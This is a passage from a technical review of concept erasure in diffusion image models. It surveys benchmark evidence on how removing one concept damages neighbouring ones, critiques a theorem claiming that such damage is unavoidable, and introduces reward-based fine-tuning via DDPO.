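Closeness to the target doesn't by itself determine which neighbours are damaged. ESD halved the score for panther but barely changed the score for tiger, although the two animals belong to the same genus. After the removal of "goat", UCE cut sheep from 0.99 to 0.37, while AdvUnlearn left sheep at 0.95 but cut ibex from 0.46 to 0.14. When "seal" was the target, its own score rose from 0.53 to 0.68 under ESD and 0.74 under UCE, while the scores for "fur seal" and "harbor seal" fell. This may be because CLIP confuses closely related labels, so individual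 scores in these tables are less reliable than the averages.

### Neighbours that survive may look worse

Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to score images for visible flaws, because CLIP can still recognise a tiger whose legs are misplaced. Higher scores mean fewer flaws. They scored three methods, UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn. Removing "cat" lowered the average score from 87.7 to between 72.4 and 74.6, depending on the method, and lowered a separate score for aesthetic appeal from 80.9 to about 72–74. Removing "lock" increased flaws but did not lower the aesthetic score. Typical faults were misaligned body parts, cropped or shrunken subjects, garbled text and a lack of sharpness.

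Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of images of concepts that the edit should have left intact. Each pair had one image from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. The participants preferred the original images for overall quality and lack of distortion, but were closer to neutral on which image matched its label better. The CLIP tests, which showed only a small loss of accuracy for UCE, therefore missed part of the damage.

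Erasing more terms sometimes helped. When Amara and colleagues erased a target together with its paraphrases, the flaw score for visually similar concepts averaged 78.3, compared with 71.9 when they erased the target alone and 71.4 when they erased it with unrelated concepts.

### Does damage fall with distance from the target?

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *UnlearnCanvas*. They rendered photographs of 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. Every generated picture then has a known style and object, which a trained classifier can check.

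One experiment tested nine methods of removing a single combination of style and object, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. ESD removed the target in 91% of images, but it kept only 5% of the pictures that shared the target's style (such as Van Gogh cats) and 15% of those that shared its object (Picasso dogs). It kept 84% of those that shared neither (Picasso cats). All nine methods kept these unrelated pictures best, though UCE kept only 35% of them.

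This pattern is less clear for broader targets. When the target was a whole style or a whole kind of object, Zhang and colleagues compared retention in the target's own domain, such as other styles after removing a style, with retention across domains, such as objects after removing a style. The target's own domain suffered less in 14 of the 18 comparisons, although it should suffer more if damage simply fades with distance. After removing a style, for example, UCE kept 60% accuracy on other styles and 48% on objects. ESD showed the opposite, keeping 81% on other styles and 94% on objects. However, domain is a crude measure of closeness. The 59 remaining styles include many that look nothing like the target, and averaging over all of them can hide severe damage to a few.

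Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, measured closeness more finely. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". They then measured how close each prompt outside the set to be removed was to the target, using CLIP similarity and the number of differing attributes. Accuracy was lowest for the closest prompts by either measure. For example, after any of the six methods removed "blue couch", the model could not draw a blue chair. Average accuracy on all the concepts meant to survive fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. This loss is far wider than the EraseBench results suggest, since balloons and houses were unaffected there.

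The concepts that CLIP places near a target can also surprise a person. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, removed 33 celebrities, artistic styles, copyrighted characters and categories of unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each target, they took the 100 words that CLIP rated closest to it from WordNet, a large English lexical database, and generated ten images per word. Removing Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon, also damaged images of fruit. The original model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten images, compared with two after unlearning with ESD and one with Receler. For lemons, the number fell from nine to three with ESD and one with Receler. The model edited with MACE still drew bananas, but one example is the wrong colour, which suggests that the edit removed yellow along with Pikachu. These figures illustrate the effect but don't establish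 its typical size, because they come from ten images per word and the examples were picked by hand.

*I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) is the largest test of whether similarity predicts damage. The researchers removed each of 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4, once with each of three methods, which gave 900 edited models. Each model then generated images of all 100 concepts in its group, to show how removing one concept affected the other 99. The researchers compared five measures of damage with four measures of similarity, based on text, images, the model's internal activations and shared attributes.

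No similarity measure predicted damage well across all groups and methods. One of the clearer relationships, for scenes, had a correlation of -0.278, so similarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in damage. Similarity was more useful for finding the worst cases. With SPARE, a method based on self-distillation, the scene most similar to the target was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. With MUNBa, another method, which did far more damage overall, the match was barely better than chance.

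The relationship may look weak partly because of a mistake that Benitez Pereira and colleagues report. For people and scenes, they used different random noise to generate the images before and after unlearning, which makes the comparisons less precise. They fixed this only for dog breeds. This imprecision would normally be more likely to hide a relationship than to create one.

Individual cases vary widely too. When UCE removed the giant schnauzer, the four most damaged breeds were the four most similar to it. Two of them, the Russian black terrier and the Bouvier des Flandres, lost more of their match to the prompt than the schnauzer did. But for 2.7% of the targets, more similar concepts tended to improve slightly. After the racing driver Michael Schumacher was removed, his fellow driver Rubens Barrichello was among the five people whose images improved most.

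These results suggest that, on average, an edit is more likely to damage a close neighbour than an unrelated concept. But similarity alone does not reliably predict which neighbours an edit will damage.

### Does stronger erasure cost more?

Increasing the strength of one method can make damage worse, as happened when Gandikota and colleagues raised ESD's strength setting to remove nudity. Comparing different methods is harder because they differ in design as well as strength. Moon and colleagues report these averages over all their target categories:

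| Method | Images still showing the target | Images showing the requested neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65% | 59% |
| Concept Ablation | 30% | 53% |
| UCE | 25% | 54% |
| SLD | 23% | 50% |
| Selective Amnesia | 17% | 13% |
| MACE | 15% | 31% |
| ESD | 14% | 26% |
| Receler | 9% | 32% |

SLD steers the sampler away from the target without changing the weights. Selective Amnesia treats forgetting as a form of continual learning and protects weights that matter for the remaining data.

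The three methods that most often failed to remove the target kept at least half of the neighbours' images correct, and the other four kept less than a third. Among those four, stronger removal didn't mean more damage. Receler removed the target most often and also kept the most neighbour images correct, while Selective Amnesia removed it least often and did by far the most damage. The difference in damage is clearest for celebrities, where UCE and Selective Amnesia both reduced the target to 0.2% of images or less. Neighbours were still correct in 37% of images after UCE but only 10% after Selective Amnesia, compared with 48% in the original model.

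Saha and colleagues found even less sign of a trade-off between removal and preservation. In their CLIP results, SPM removed targets least completely and did the most damage to the concepts it was meant to preserve. RECE removed the most and preserved other concepts better than every method except UCE. In *UnlearnCanvas*, SalUn removed objects in 87% of images and kept 96% accuracy on other objects, while Concept Ablation removed them in only 47% and kept 90%.

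Methods also rank differently across benchmarks. UCE did the least damage in EraseBench and in the studies by Moon et al. and Saha et al., but it was among the most damaging methods in UnlearnCanvas. The benchmarks differ in their models, targets, settings and definitions of when a concept has survived, any of which might explain the reversal. *eval-unlearn* (2026) tries to reduce these differences by running methods on a common base model with nine standard metrics, including retention.

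Damage can also accumulate over repeated edits. When Zhang and colleagues used UCE to remove styles one after another, its average accuracy on the remaining concepts fell from 81% to 29% at the second removal request.

### Damage inside a prompt

An edit can also spoil a benign object that appears in the same prompt as the target. Saha and colleagues wrote prompts that paired a target and its attribute with an object that should survive, such as a wooden bench with a bird. After unlearning "bench", one model drew a wooden bird. The second object took on the target's attribute in 35% of images from the original model and in 52% to 61% after unlearning, depending on the method.

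Saha and colleagues visualised the cross-attention for these prompts and found that the weight for "wooden" moved from the missing bench to the bird. This fits the idea that the edit removed the object but not its adjective, which then applied to something else in the image.

Erasing "blue couch" can make a model lose blue chairs too, but the edits were also too narrow. When Saha and colleagues removed a whole category such as "vehicle", prompts for its members, such as cars, usually still worked. In nine of eleven categories, over 75% of the images from these prompts still showed what the edit should have removed, whichever method they used.

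Another test of damage is whether the rest of a prompt still appears in the image when the target is removed. *Six-CD* (2024) defines retainability this way, for a dataset that covers harm, nudity, celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles. A method can do well on this test and badly on one that asks for a neighbouring concept by name, or the reverse. In a similar test, Moon and colleagues found that 56% of the other things named in a prompt appeared in the original model's images, compared with 50% for Receler and 60% for Concept Ablation. They suggest that leaving out the target can make it easier for the model to fit in everything else.

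### Retained examples change the damage

Many methods train on a set of concepts to preserve, so some of the measured damage may come from what that set leaves out. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tested this by varying the set while using SPARE to replace a football field with the moon. They measured the change in CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches its prompt. The score for an outdoor basketball court fell by 13.0 with the default set and by 15.9 when the set contained no sports scenes, but rose by 0.1 when it contained only sports scenes. Preserving sports scenes did not weaken the removal in this case, as the football field's own score fell by 15.2, compared with 9.9 under the default.

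Amara and colleagues had less success with adding neighbours, such as tiger and panther, to the retained set. As they added more, the neighbours' images improved but still contained distortions, and the model gradually began generating the erased target again. Redirecting the target to an anchor, for example Van Gogh to Post-Impressionism, did not consistently help. Their evidence here consists of example images, and the football-field test covers one target and one method, so we can't tell from either result how much a better retained set can achieve.

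### Beyond Stable Diffusion 1.x

Almost all of these measurements come from a single generation of models. EraseBench and I-CARE use Stable Diffusion 1.4, Moon and colleagues use version 1.5, and UnlearnCanvas uses a fine-tuned copy of 1.5. Saha and colleagues also tested version 2.1 and report similar results, so the damage isn't limited to the 1.x models. But version 2.1 belongs to the same family. The main results of these five benchmarks don't cover newer models such as Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, so they don't show whether the same edits would do as much damage in those models.

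## Can strong erasure spare neighbouring concepts?

Adding known neighbours to the retained set has had mixed results, and an editor can't list every concept that an edit might damage. Newer methods therefore search for those concepts automatically, pick a less disruptive anchor, or change less of the model. They reduce the damage, but Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that no method can eliminate it. In their view, if a model represents two concepts with overlapping patterns of activity, thoroughly erasing one must disturb the other.

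### Protecting the concepts most at risk

Many methods protect a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt, in the hope of preserving the model's other concepts. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They removed "nudity" from one copy and "garbage truck" from another, then compared how well each model's images matched a range of prompts. Removing nudity mainly affected "women", "men" and "person", while removing garbage trucks mainly affected "boat", "car" and "bus". Neutral prompts barely changed, so protecting them does little for the concepts that erasure affects most.

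Their method, adversarial preservation, looks for the concept that the edit is currently damaging most and protects that one. As before, $c$ is the target and the star marks the original model. With $n$ for a neutral prompt and $r$ for the concept to protect, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_r\;\Big[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon^*(n)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(r)-\epsilon^*(r)\rVert^2\Big]$$

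The first term redirects the target to the neutral prompt. The second measures how far the edit has moved the protected concept $r$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. Before each weight update, the algorithm searches for the $r$ that has moved most, so the protected concept can change during training.

When Bui and colleagues let the text vector for $r$ move freely, starting from "garbage truck", it soon represented only a background in the truck's colours. To keep the result meaningful, they now restrict the search for $r$ to weighted choices from a vocabulary of real words.

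The test of adversarial preservation used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised kinds of object, and removed five at a time. A classifier's first guess was right for 78% of the original model's images. After adversarial preservation, it was right for 55% of images of the five remaining objects, compared with 44% after Concept Ablation and 23% after UCE, the closed-form edit. Adversarial preservation still removed the targets from 98.6% of images. But the objects in Imagenette, such as golf balls, churches, parachutes and French horns, have little in common, so this result concerns broad damage more than damage to neighbours.

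### Choosing a closer anchor

The anchor also affects how much the model has to change. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, using 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. When they redirected "English springer", a breed of spaniel, to an empty prompt, the model stopped drawing the breed and drew other dogs less well. Most concepts in the other four groups hardly changed. The exceptions were bell cotes and oboes, which got worse whichever concept was removed. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time.

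They then removed one concept from each group using seven different anchors. A synonym did the least damage but left much of the target in place. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best balance came from a close relative that wasn't a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer, or a moving van for a garbage truck.

Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), the method that Bui and colleagues built on this finding, chooses the anchor $a$ during training:

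$$\min_\theta\,\max_a\;\Big[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon^*(a)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon^*(a)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Maximising the first term steers the search away from synonyms, because their output is too similar to the target's. Maximising the second favours concepts that the edit is damaging, which tend to be closely related to the target. The anchor can be a mixture of several words. When the target was nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

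On the same Imagenette test, models edited with AGE generated the remaining objects correctly in 74% of images, compared with 55% for adversarial preservation. AGE also removed the target objects from 98.1% of the images meant to show them. When the targets were artists' styles, AGE preserved the remaining styles slightly better than adversarial preservation but removed the target style slightly less.

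A close anchor suits a narrow request, like removing one breed while keeping other dogs. The choice is less obvious when the target is the whole category, since a close anchor such as "Clumber spaniel" is also a dog. Generic anchors are also still in use. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) has the user choose them, for example "laptop" for MacBook and "robot" for R2-D2. When erasing a celebrity or an artist's style, it also protects 50 randomly sampled celebrities or styles, without searching for those most at risk.

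### Changing less of the model

Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) adds small trainable gates to the attention layers. Wang and colleagues describe the gates as nonlinear and residual, meaning that each adds a correction to a layer's existing output. An anchoring loss discourages corrections for concepts that should survive. In principle, a nonlinear gate can respond to "cat" and add almost nothing for "lynx", even if their text vectors are similar. The linear edits described earlier can't separate two similar vectors as easily.

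*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST, which tunes only the neurons that matter most for the target concept. SalUn also restricts which weights can change, but it chooses them once, before training. Mansi and colleagues found that the set of important neurons changes at every step, so a fixed choice soon goes out of date. TRUST therefore reselects neurons during training. It selects them by their effect on how well the image matches the prompt, whereas SalUn uses the error in the predicted noise. When Mansi and colleagues updated SalUn's kind of selection at every step, it still needed over five times as many steps as TRUST.

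TRUST can also erase a combination, such as "child drinking beer", and leave "child" and "beer" intact. Mansi and colleagues report that erasure changed FID by only 0.016, but a pooled score is a weak measure of damage to close neighbours.

Another approach, from *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), confines the edit to part of the picture. At each denoising step, it runs the network once to find where the image attends to words that still carry the target concept, then again with that attention reduced in those places. This should help preserve benign objects in the same picture. Whether it spares a lynx when "cat" is erased depends partly on whether it treats the word "lynx" as a trace of "cat".

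### Why overlap might make damage unavoidable

All of these methods are based on the assumption that better engineering can separate the target from its neighbours. Wang and colleagues dispute this with an argument about activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes. For each prompt $p$, they record the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising and average it over the image to get a vector $\Phi(p)$.

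A concept's activation region, $R_c$, contains the vectors for all the prompts whose images show that concept. Prompts for horses, ponies and donkeys produce vectors close together, while those for castles lie elsewhere. Wang and colleagues thicken each region by a radius $\rho$, so that nearby vectors count as part of it, and define the overlap coefficient as

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_c^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c'\neq c}R_{c'}^{(\rho)}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

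This is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

Two more numbers describe the edit, and smaller values are better for both. An edit is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt produces the target with probability above $\varepsilon$. This includes indirect prompts like "a jockey at the racetrack", which can produce a horse without naming one. The other number, $\gamma$, is an upper limit on how far the edit moves the activations for other concepts, averaged over their prompts.

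The main assumption is that images change smoothly with activations. If $g(p)$ is the probability that prompt $p$ produces the target, then for some constant $L$,

$$|g_{\text{old}}(p)-g_{\text{new}}(p)|\le L\,\lVert\Phi_{\text{old}}(p)-\Phi_{\text{new}}(p)\rVert$$

and the same limit applies when comparing two prompts within one model. A small movement can therefore cause only a small change in how often the target appears. Wang and colleagues also assume that erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance, $\Delta$.

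The proof has three steps:

1. A prompt in the target's region originally produces the target with probability 1. After the edit, the probability is at most $\varepsilon$. By the smoothness condition, the activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of that region. Wang and colleagues assume that at least the same fraction of all non-target prompts falls in the shared part, and that those prompts move by at least the same distance.
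3. Multiplying the fraction by the distance gives a minimum for the average movement:

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, then $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ can't both be zero, so perfect erasure rules out perfect preservation. The theorem applies to any method, whether it retrains weights, edits them by formula or intervenes during generation.

To estimate $L$, Wang and colleagues varied prompts for ten concepts, with changes ranging from swapping in a synonym to naming a different thing. The chance of seeing the original concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of movement. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, that implies a minimum movement of about 5.5 within the target's region. Any finite set of prompts will satisfy the assumption for some $L$, so the test estimates $L$ more than it confirms the assumption. The test also used only the original model,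 while the proof compares the original with an edited one.

Removing "horse" with each of six methods moved the target's activations by roughly 6 to 16 units on average. TRUST moved activations by 15.8 units for horse prompts, 8.8 for prompts for ponies, donkeys and deer, and 3.1 for prompts for castles and cars.

### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Nobody can measure the volume of these regions directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate the overlap from samples. They collect activations from 50 prompts for the target, ten candidate neighbours and three unrelated controls. They count a candidate as a neighbour if its average activation is close enough to the target's. The estimated overlap is the share of the target's samples that lie near at least one neighbour sample. It was 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

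They then removed these five targets with thirteen methods. CLIP gave each image one label from a list of 65. Erasure is the percentage of images generated from prompts naming the target that CLIP labelled as something else. Preservation is accuracy on the neighbours as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

RECE extends UCE by finding text vectors that bring the target back and removing those too. EraseDiff fine-tunes the model in a nested procedure that balances erasing the target with retaining other concepts. SEOT and SAFREE alter the prompt's text vectors during generation, and SAeUron switches off internal features linked to the target.

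| Method | Erasure | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron (no castle) | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 as printed | 18.0 |

No method scored both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for preservation. TRUST and CPE came closest, which suggests that their protective designs help. STEREO, which hardens the model against prompts that recover the target, did by far the most damage. Unrelated concepts were preserved much better than neighbours, at 85% or more under every method except STEREO (70.8%). The comparison did not include adversarial preservation or AGE.

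STEREO's printed erasure score of 99.8 is wrong. Wang and colleagues say elsewhere that it scored 100 on four targets and 93 on cat, which averages 98.6. Their detailed results give 99.5 rather than 100 for bear, which would make the average 98.5. STEREO keeps its place in the comparison, but its corrected erasure score is level with that of AdvUnlearn, which preserved four times as much.

Averaging over targets also hides a few successes. SEOT removed castles from 98% of images and preserved 98% of their neighbours. For AdvUnlearn, the figures were 100% and 83%. Wang and colleagues think these results support their argument, because castle has the lowest overlap of the five targets.

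### Are puppies neighbours of dogs?

The list of neighbours raises a problem for that reading. Here are the neighbours that Wang and colleagues' procedure selected, divided by whether they are themselves examples of the target:

| Target | Overlap | Examples of the target | Other neighbours | Preservation under STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | none clearly | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 31.96 |
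| Cat | 0.77 | kitten | lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.60 |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, stallion, foal | donkey, zebra, mule | 14.71 |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, polar bear, panda, cub | koala | 13.75 |
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | none | 1.81 |

All five neighbours of "dog" are dogs. STEREO's score of 1.81 therefore means that after it removed dogs, the model could hardly draw puppies or labradors either. Most people would call that successful erasure. EraseBench likewise counts the erasure of "cat" as a failure if the model can still draw kittens.

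The theorem's definition of a robust edit agrees with EraseBench. An edit is robust only if no prompt produces the target, and a picture of a labrador contains a dog. A model therefore cannot remove every dog and keep labradors, however it arranges its activations. The experiment does not detect this conflict because CLIP gives each image only one label. If CLIP labels a picture of a labrador "labrador", the picture counts towards erasure when the prompt was "a dog" and towards preservation when the prompt was "a labrador".

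Across the five targets, STEREO's preservation falls with each increase in overlap, and Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that overlap determines the damage. But the share of neighbours that are examples of the target rises in the same order, from none for castle to one in five for cat, four in seven for horse, four in five for bear and all five for dog. Because the two rise together, the results for these five targets can't show which one explains the damage.

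The overlap estimate depends heavily on these examples. Samples of "mare" alone cover 0.78 of the horse region, nearly all of the 0.81 total. Donkeys cover 0.41 of the region, zebras 0.30 and mules 0.22. The overlap between horses and other animals could therefore be as low as 0.41, if the area covered by donkeys includes the areas covered by zebras and mules.

STEREO still does badly if subtypes of the target, such as kittens, are not counted as neighbours. Its average score for the five neighbours of "cat" was 27.6, so even if kittens scored zero, the four wild cats would average only 34.5. It damaged fortresses, palaces and the other neighbours of "castle" nearly as badly, and none of these is plainly a castle. Together with the harm to tigers and panthers in EraseBench, this is good evidence that strong erasure can damage concepts that are clearly distinct from the target.

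Other methods could pass or fail depending on whether kittens count as neighbours of "cat". AdvUnlearn scored 100 for erasing "cat" and 72.4 for preserving its neighbours. If kittens had disappeared entirely, the wild cats would average 90.5, above the mark of 80. That extreme case is unlikely, since AdvUnlearn left most kittens intact in EraseBench.

### Gaps in the proof

The weakest part of the proof is the step from the target concept's region to the prompts for other concepts. The coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, but an average over all other concepts requires a share of the prompts for those concepts. Wang and colleagues assume that the second share is at least as large as $\kappa$, and say in their appendix that this holds when prompts are spread roughly evenly over each concept's region.

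A high $\kappa$ doesn't guarantee that many non-target prompts fall in the shared part. Suppose a model knows horses and 1,000 other concepts, all with regions of the same size. The other regions don't overlap one another, but together they cover 80% of the horse region, so $\kappa$ is 0.8. If prompts are spread evenly, only 0.8/1,000, or 0.08%, of non-target prompts fall in the shared part, but the proof needs 80%.

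The measurements for "horse" point to the same problem. With an overlap of 0.81 and a minimum movement of 5.5, the bound requires an average movement of about 4.4 across all other concepts. STEREO moved unrelated concepts by 2.1 and neighbours by about 9.0. The average would reach 4.4 only if a third of everything the model can draw were a neighbour of "horse". These figures are rough, but the share of neighbours in a general image model is surely far smaller.

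Averaging over neighbours alone would avoid much of this dilution. The proof would then need a measure of the share of neighbours' prompts in the overlap, because even a small group of neighbours can extend far beyond the target's region.

The proof has a second gap, which concerns prompts near the target's region but outside it. If a prompt such as "a donkey" never produces a horse, robust erasure requires no movement there, because the prompt's probability of showing the target is already zero. The proof nevertheless assigns these prompts the same minimum movement as horse prompts, on the grounds that movement should vary continuously across prompts.

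The smoothness condition supports a weaker conclusion. If a prompt's activation lies within $\rho$ of the target's region, the prompt originally produced the target with probability at least $1-L\rho$. Erasure must lower that to $\varepsilon$, which requires a movement of at least

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}-\rho$$

This is positive only when $1-L\rho$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, and in that case the prompt already produced the target more often than robust erasure allows. The stated condition therefore forces movement only for prompts that sometimes produced the target, such as "a puppy" for dogs. For a neighbour that never produces it, the proof relies on the extra claim about continuity.

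Real edits tend to move such neighbours, since the same weights process both prompts. Many methods are therefore likely to cause damage, but some method might still avoid it. The linear calculation earlier in the report included an edit that didn't move one neighbour at all, though it moved some other concepts further.

### Moved activations and damaged images

Even a sound lower bound on how far activations move would not guarantee any visible damage. The smoothness condition limits how much an image can change when its activation moves a given distance, but it doesn't require the image to change at all. An edit could move the activation for "a donkey" a long way in a direction that has little effect on the picture.

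Wang and colleagues removed "dog" with ESD and with STEREO and measured how far the activations for its neighbours moved. The averages were similar, at 235 for ESD and 257 for STEREO. (These are much larger than the earlier distances because this measurement did not average over the image.) Yet ESD preserved 93.5% of the neighbours and STEREO only 1.8%. ESD also erased less, with a score of 75 against STEREO's 100, so the two edits were not equivalent. But the distance moved barely explains why the ESD model could still draw a beagle and the STEREO model could not.

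They also use these distances to test the bound more precisely. If a method does only the minimum damage, the same value of $L$ should fit every target. For STEREO, the five values of $L$ lay between 0.0032 and 0.0035, which seems a very close fit.

That calculation takes its distances from a later layer than its overlap estimates, whereas the theorem uses one layer for both. Wang and colleagues also estimated overlap at the later layer, where it was 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With those estimates, the values of $L$ range from about 0.0015 to 0.0050, a more than threefold difference. They say that they measured distances at the later layer because the effects of fine-tuning show up most strongly there, and that they rely only on the ranking of targets. But the ranking also changes with the later estimates. Castle has more overlap than cat, even though STEREO moved the neighbours of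 "cat" three times as far as those of "castle".

### Does overlap predict the damage?

Castle was the only target in the first set with low overlap, so Wang and colleagues added five more and tested four methods on them. The table gives the average preservation for EraseDiff, ESD, SalUn and STEREO:

| Target | Overlap | Average neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Snake | 0.37 | 65.0 |
| Fish | 0.52 | 62.0 |
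| Tree | 0.63 | 61.7 |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 61.3 |
| Car | 0.83 | 58.8 |

As the theory predicts, preservation falls steadily as overlap grows, but it drops by only 6.2 points while overlap more than doubles. The choice of method matters far more. When erasing snakes, ESD preserved 81% of the neighbours and STEREO preserved 25%. Erasure strength also varied, which may hide part of the trend, because weaker erasure would normally do less damage. ESD scored 97.9 for erasing snakes but only 39.7 for trees.

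Most of the neighbours in this set are subtypes too. Those of "snake" include cobras, pythons and rattlesnakes, and those of "tree" include oaks and pines. Wang and colleagues count ESD's result for snakes as clean erasure because it passed both marks. The model stopped drawing snakes when asked for "a snake" but still drew most of the cobras and pythons that a user requested by name.

The trend is also uneven within the original set. ESD preserved the neighbours of "dog", the target with the most overlap, better than those of "castle", the target with the least (93.5% versus 83.0%). However, it also erased dogs less thoroughly.

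Estimates of overlap also depend on when in denoising it is measured. For the target "castle", the estimate is 0.77 early in denoising, 0.27 halfway through and 0.20 later. The targets' ranking by overlap stays fairly stable throughout, so overlap may still be useful for comparing them. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring it before an edit as a warning of likely damage. The results so far support using it only as a weak warning. Separating the effect of overlap from that of subtypes would require more targets with clearly distinct neighbours.

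### Results on SDXL and FLUX

Wang and colleagues also ran ESD on two newer models, SDXL and FLUX. SDXL is a larger Stable Diffusion model with similar cross-attention layers. FLUX processes text and image together and has no equivalent layer.

| Model | Target | Overlap | Erasure | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Cat | 0.65 | 99 | 90.9 |
| SDXL | Castle | 0.72 | 91 | 85.0 |
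| SDXL | Dog | 0.92 | 77 | 77.1 |
| FLUX | Cat | not measurable | 83 | 37.8 |
| FLUX | Castle | not measurable | 85 | 40.5 |
| FLUX | Dog | not measurable | 78 | 35.6 |

Preservation on SDXL again falls as overlap rises, although three targets are too few to show a pattern. More importantly, cat and castle both pass the marks of 90 and 80. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, no reported method passed both for any target with an overlap of 0.52 or more. If there is an overlap above which erasure seriously damages neighbouring concepts, it must therefore differ between models.

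On FLUX, ESD severely damaged neighbours while preserving at least 95% of unrelated concepts, which confirms that selective damage to neighbours also happens in newer designs. Wang and colleagues couldn't test their explanation on FLUX because their substitute measure of overlap was near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots.

ESD changed different layers in each model and used different learning rates and strengths. It also trained for 500 steps on FLUX, compared with 200 on the other two models. These choices could account for some of the difference between the models, so the results don't show that FLUX is harder to edit safely.

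### How much damage is avoidable?

Strong erasure doesn't require most of the damage that STEREO does to neighbouring concepts. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of thirteen methods, SLD left the target in 0.5% of images from indirect prompts, compared with 3.5% for STEREO. SLD also scored higher on direct prompts and preserved 58.8% of neighbours, compared with STEREO's 18.0%. Wang and colleagues describe the methods as different points on a frontier, where better erasure means worse preservation of neighbours, but at least some methods are well short of any such frontier.

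Their targets were all objects, but other kinds of concept show similar room for improvement. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) compares methods that remove Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Concept Ablation barely lowered the CLIP match to Van Gogh, from 29.2 to 28.8, yet its Monet images had an FID of 139, about twice that of the other painters tested. SPM, which inserts small blocking adapters, removed Van Gogh more thoroughly, lowering the match to 24.8, and also protected Monet better, with an FID of 32.

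The same paper proposes CARE, a method that tries to separate a celebrity's distinguishing features from those that all faces share. When the target was Bruce Lee, CARE lowered the CLIP match to 18.4, compared with 20.7 for AdaVD, an earlier method. FID also improved for all four of the other celebrities reported, falling from 13.1 to 5.9 for Tom Cruise and from 6.7 to 3.3 for Marilyn Monroe. In this small test of one target and four other faces, CARE protected the other faces better without weakening erasure.

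## Why can maximising a forgetting reward destroy variety?

Reward-based optimisation adjusts a model's weights to raise its average forgetting reward. DDPO and DRaFT, two standard methods, differ in how they work out which weight changes will do this.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

An image gets its score only at the end, after perhaps 50 denoising steps, so training needs a way to credit each step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduces denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats the steps as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the model uses the prompt $y$, the step number $t$ and the current latent $z_t$ to choose the next, slightly cleaner latent $z_{t-1}$. Only the last decision earns a reward, which is the score $r(x,y)$ of the finished image $x$.

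The probability that a diffusion model will produce a particular finished image is very hard to compute. The probability of a single step is easy, because standard samplers draw the next latent from a Gaussian distribution centred on the network's prediction. DDPO can therefore estimate the gradient of the average reward from the individual steps:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t, y)\; r(x,y)\Big]$$

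Black and colleagues generate 256 images per round and compare each image's reward with the average for the same prompt. Training then makes the steps that led to above-average images more probable and those that led to below-average images less probable.

*Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that this approach works with any reward that is a single number, even a yes-or-no answer. The approach is still in use. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same sequence of decisions and lists newer algorithms for training it.

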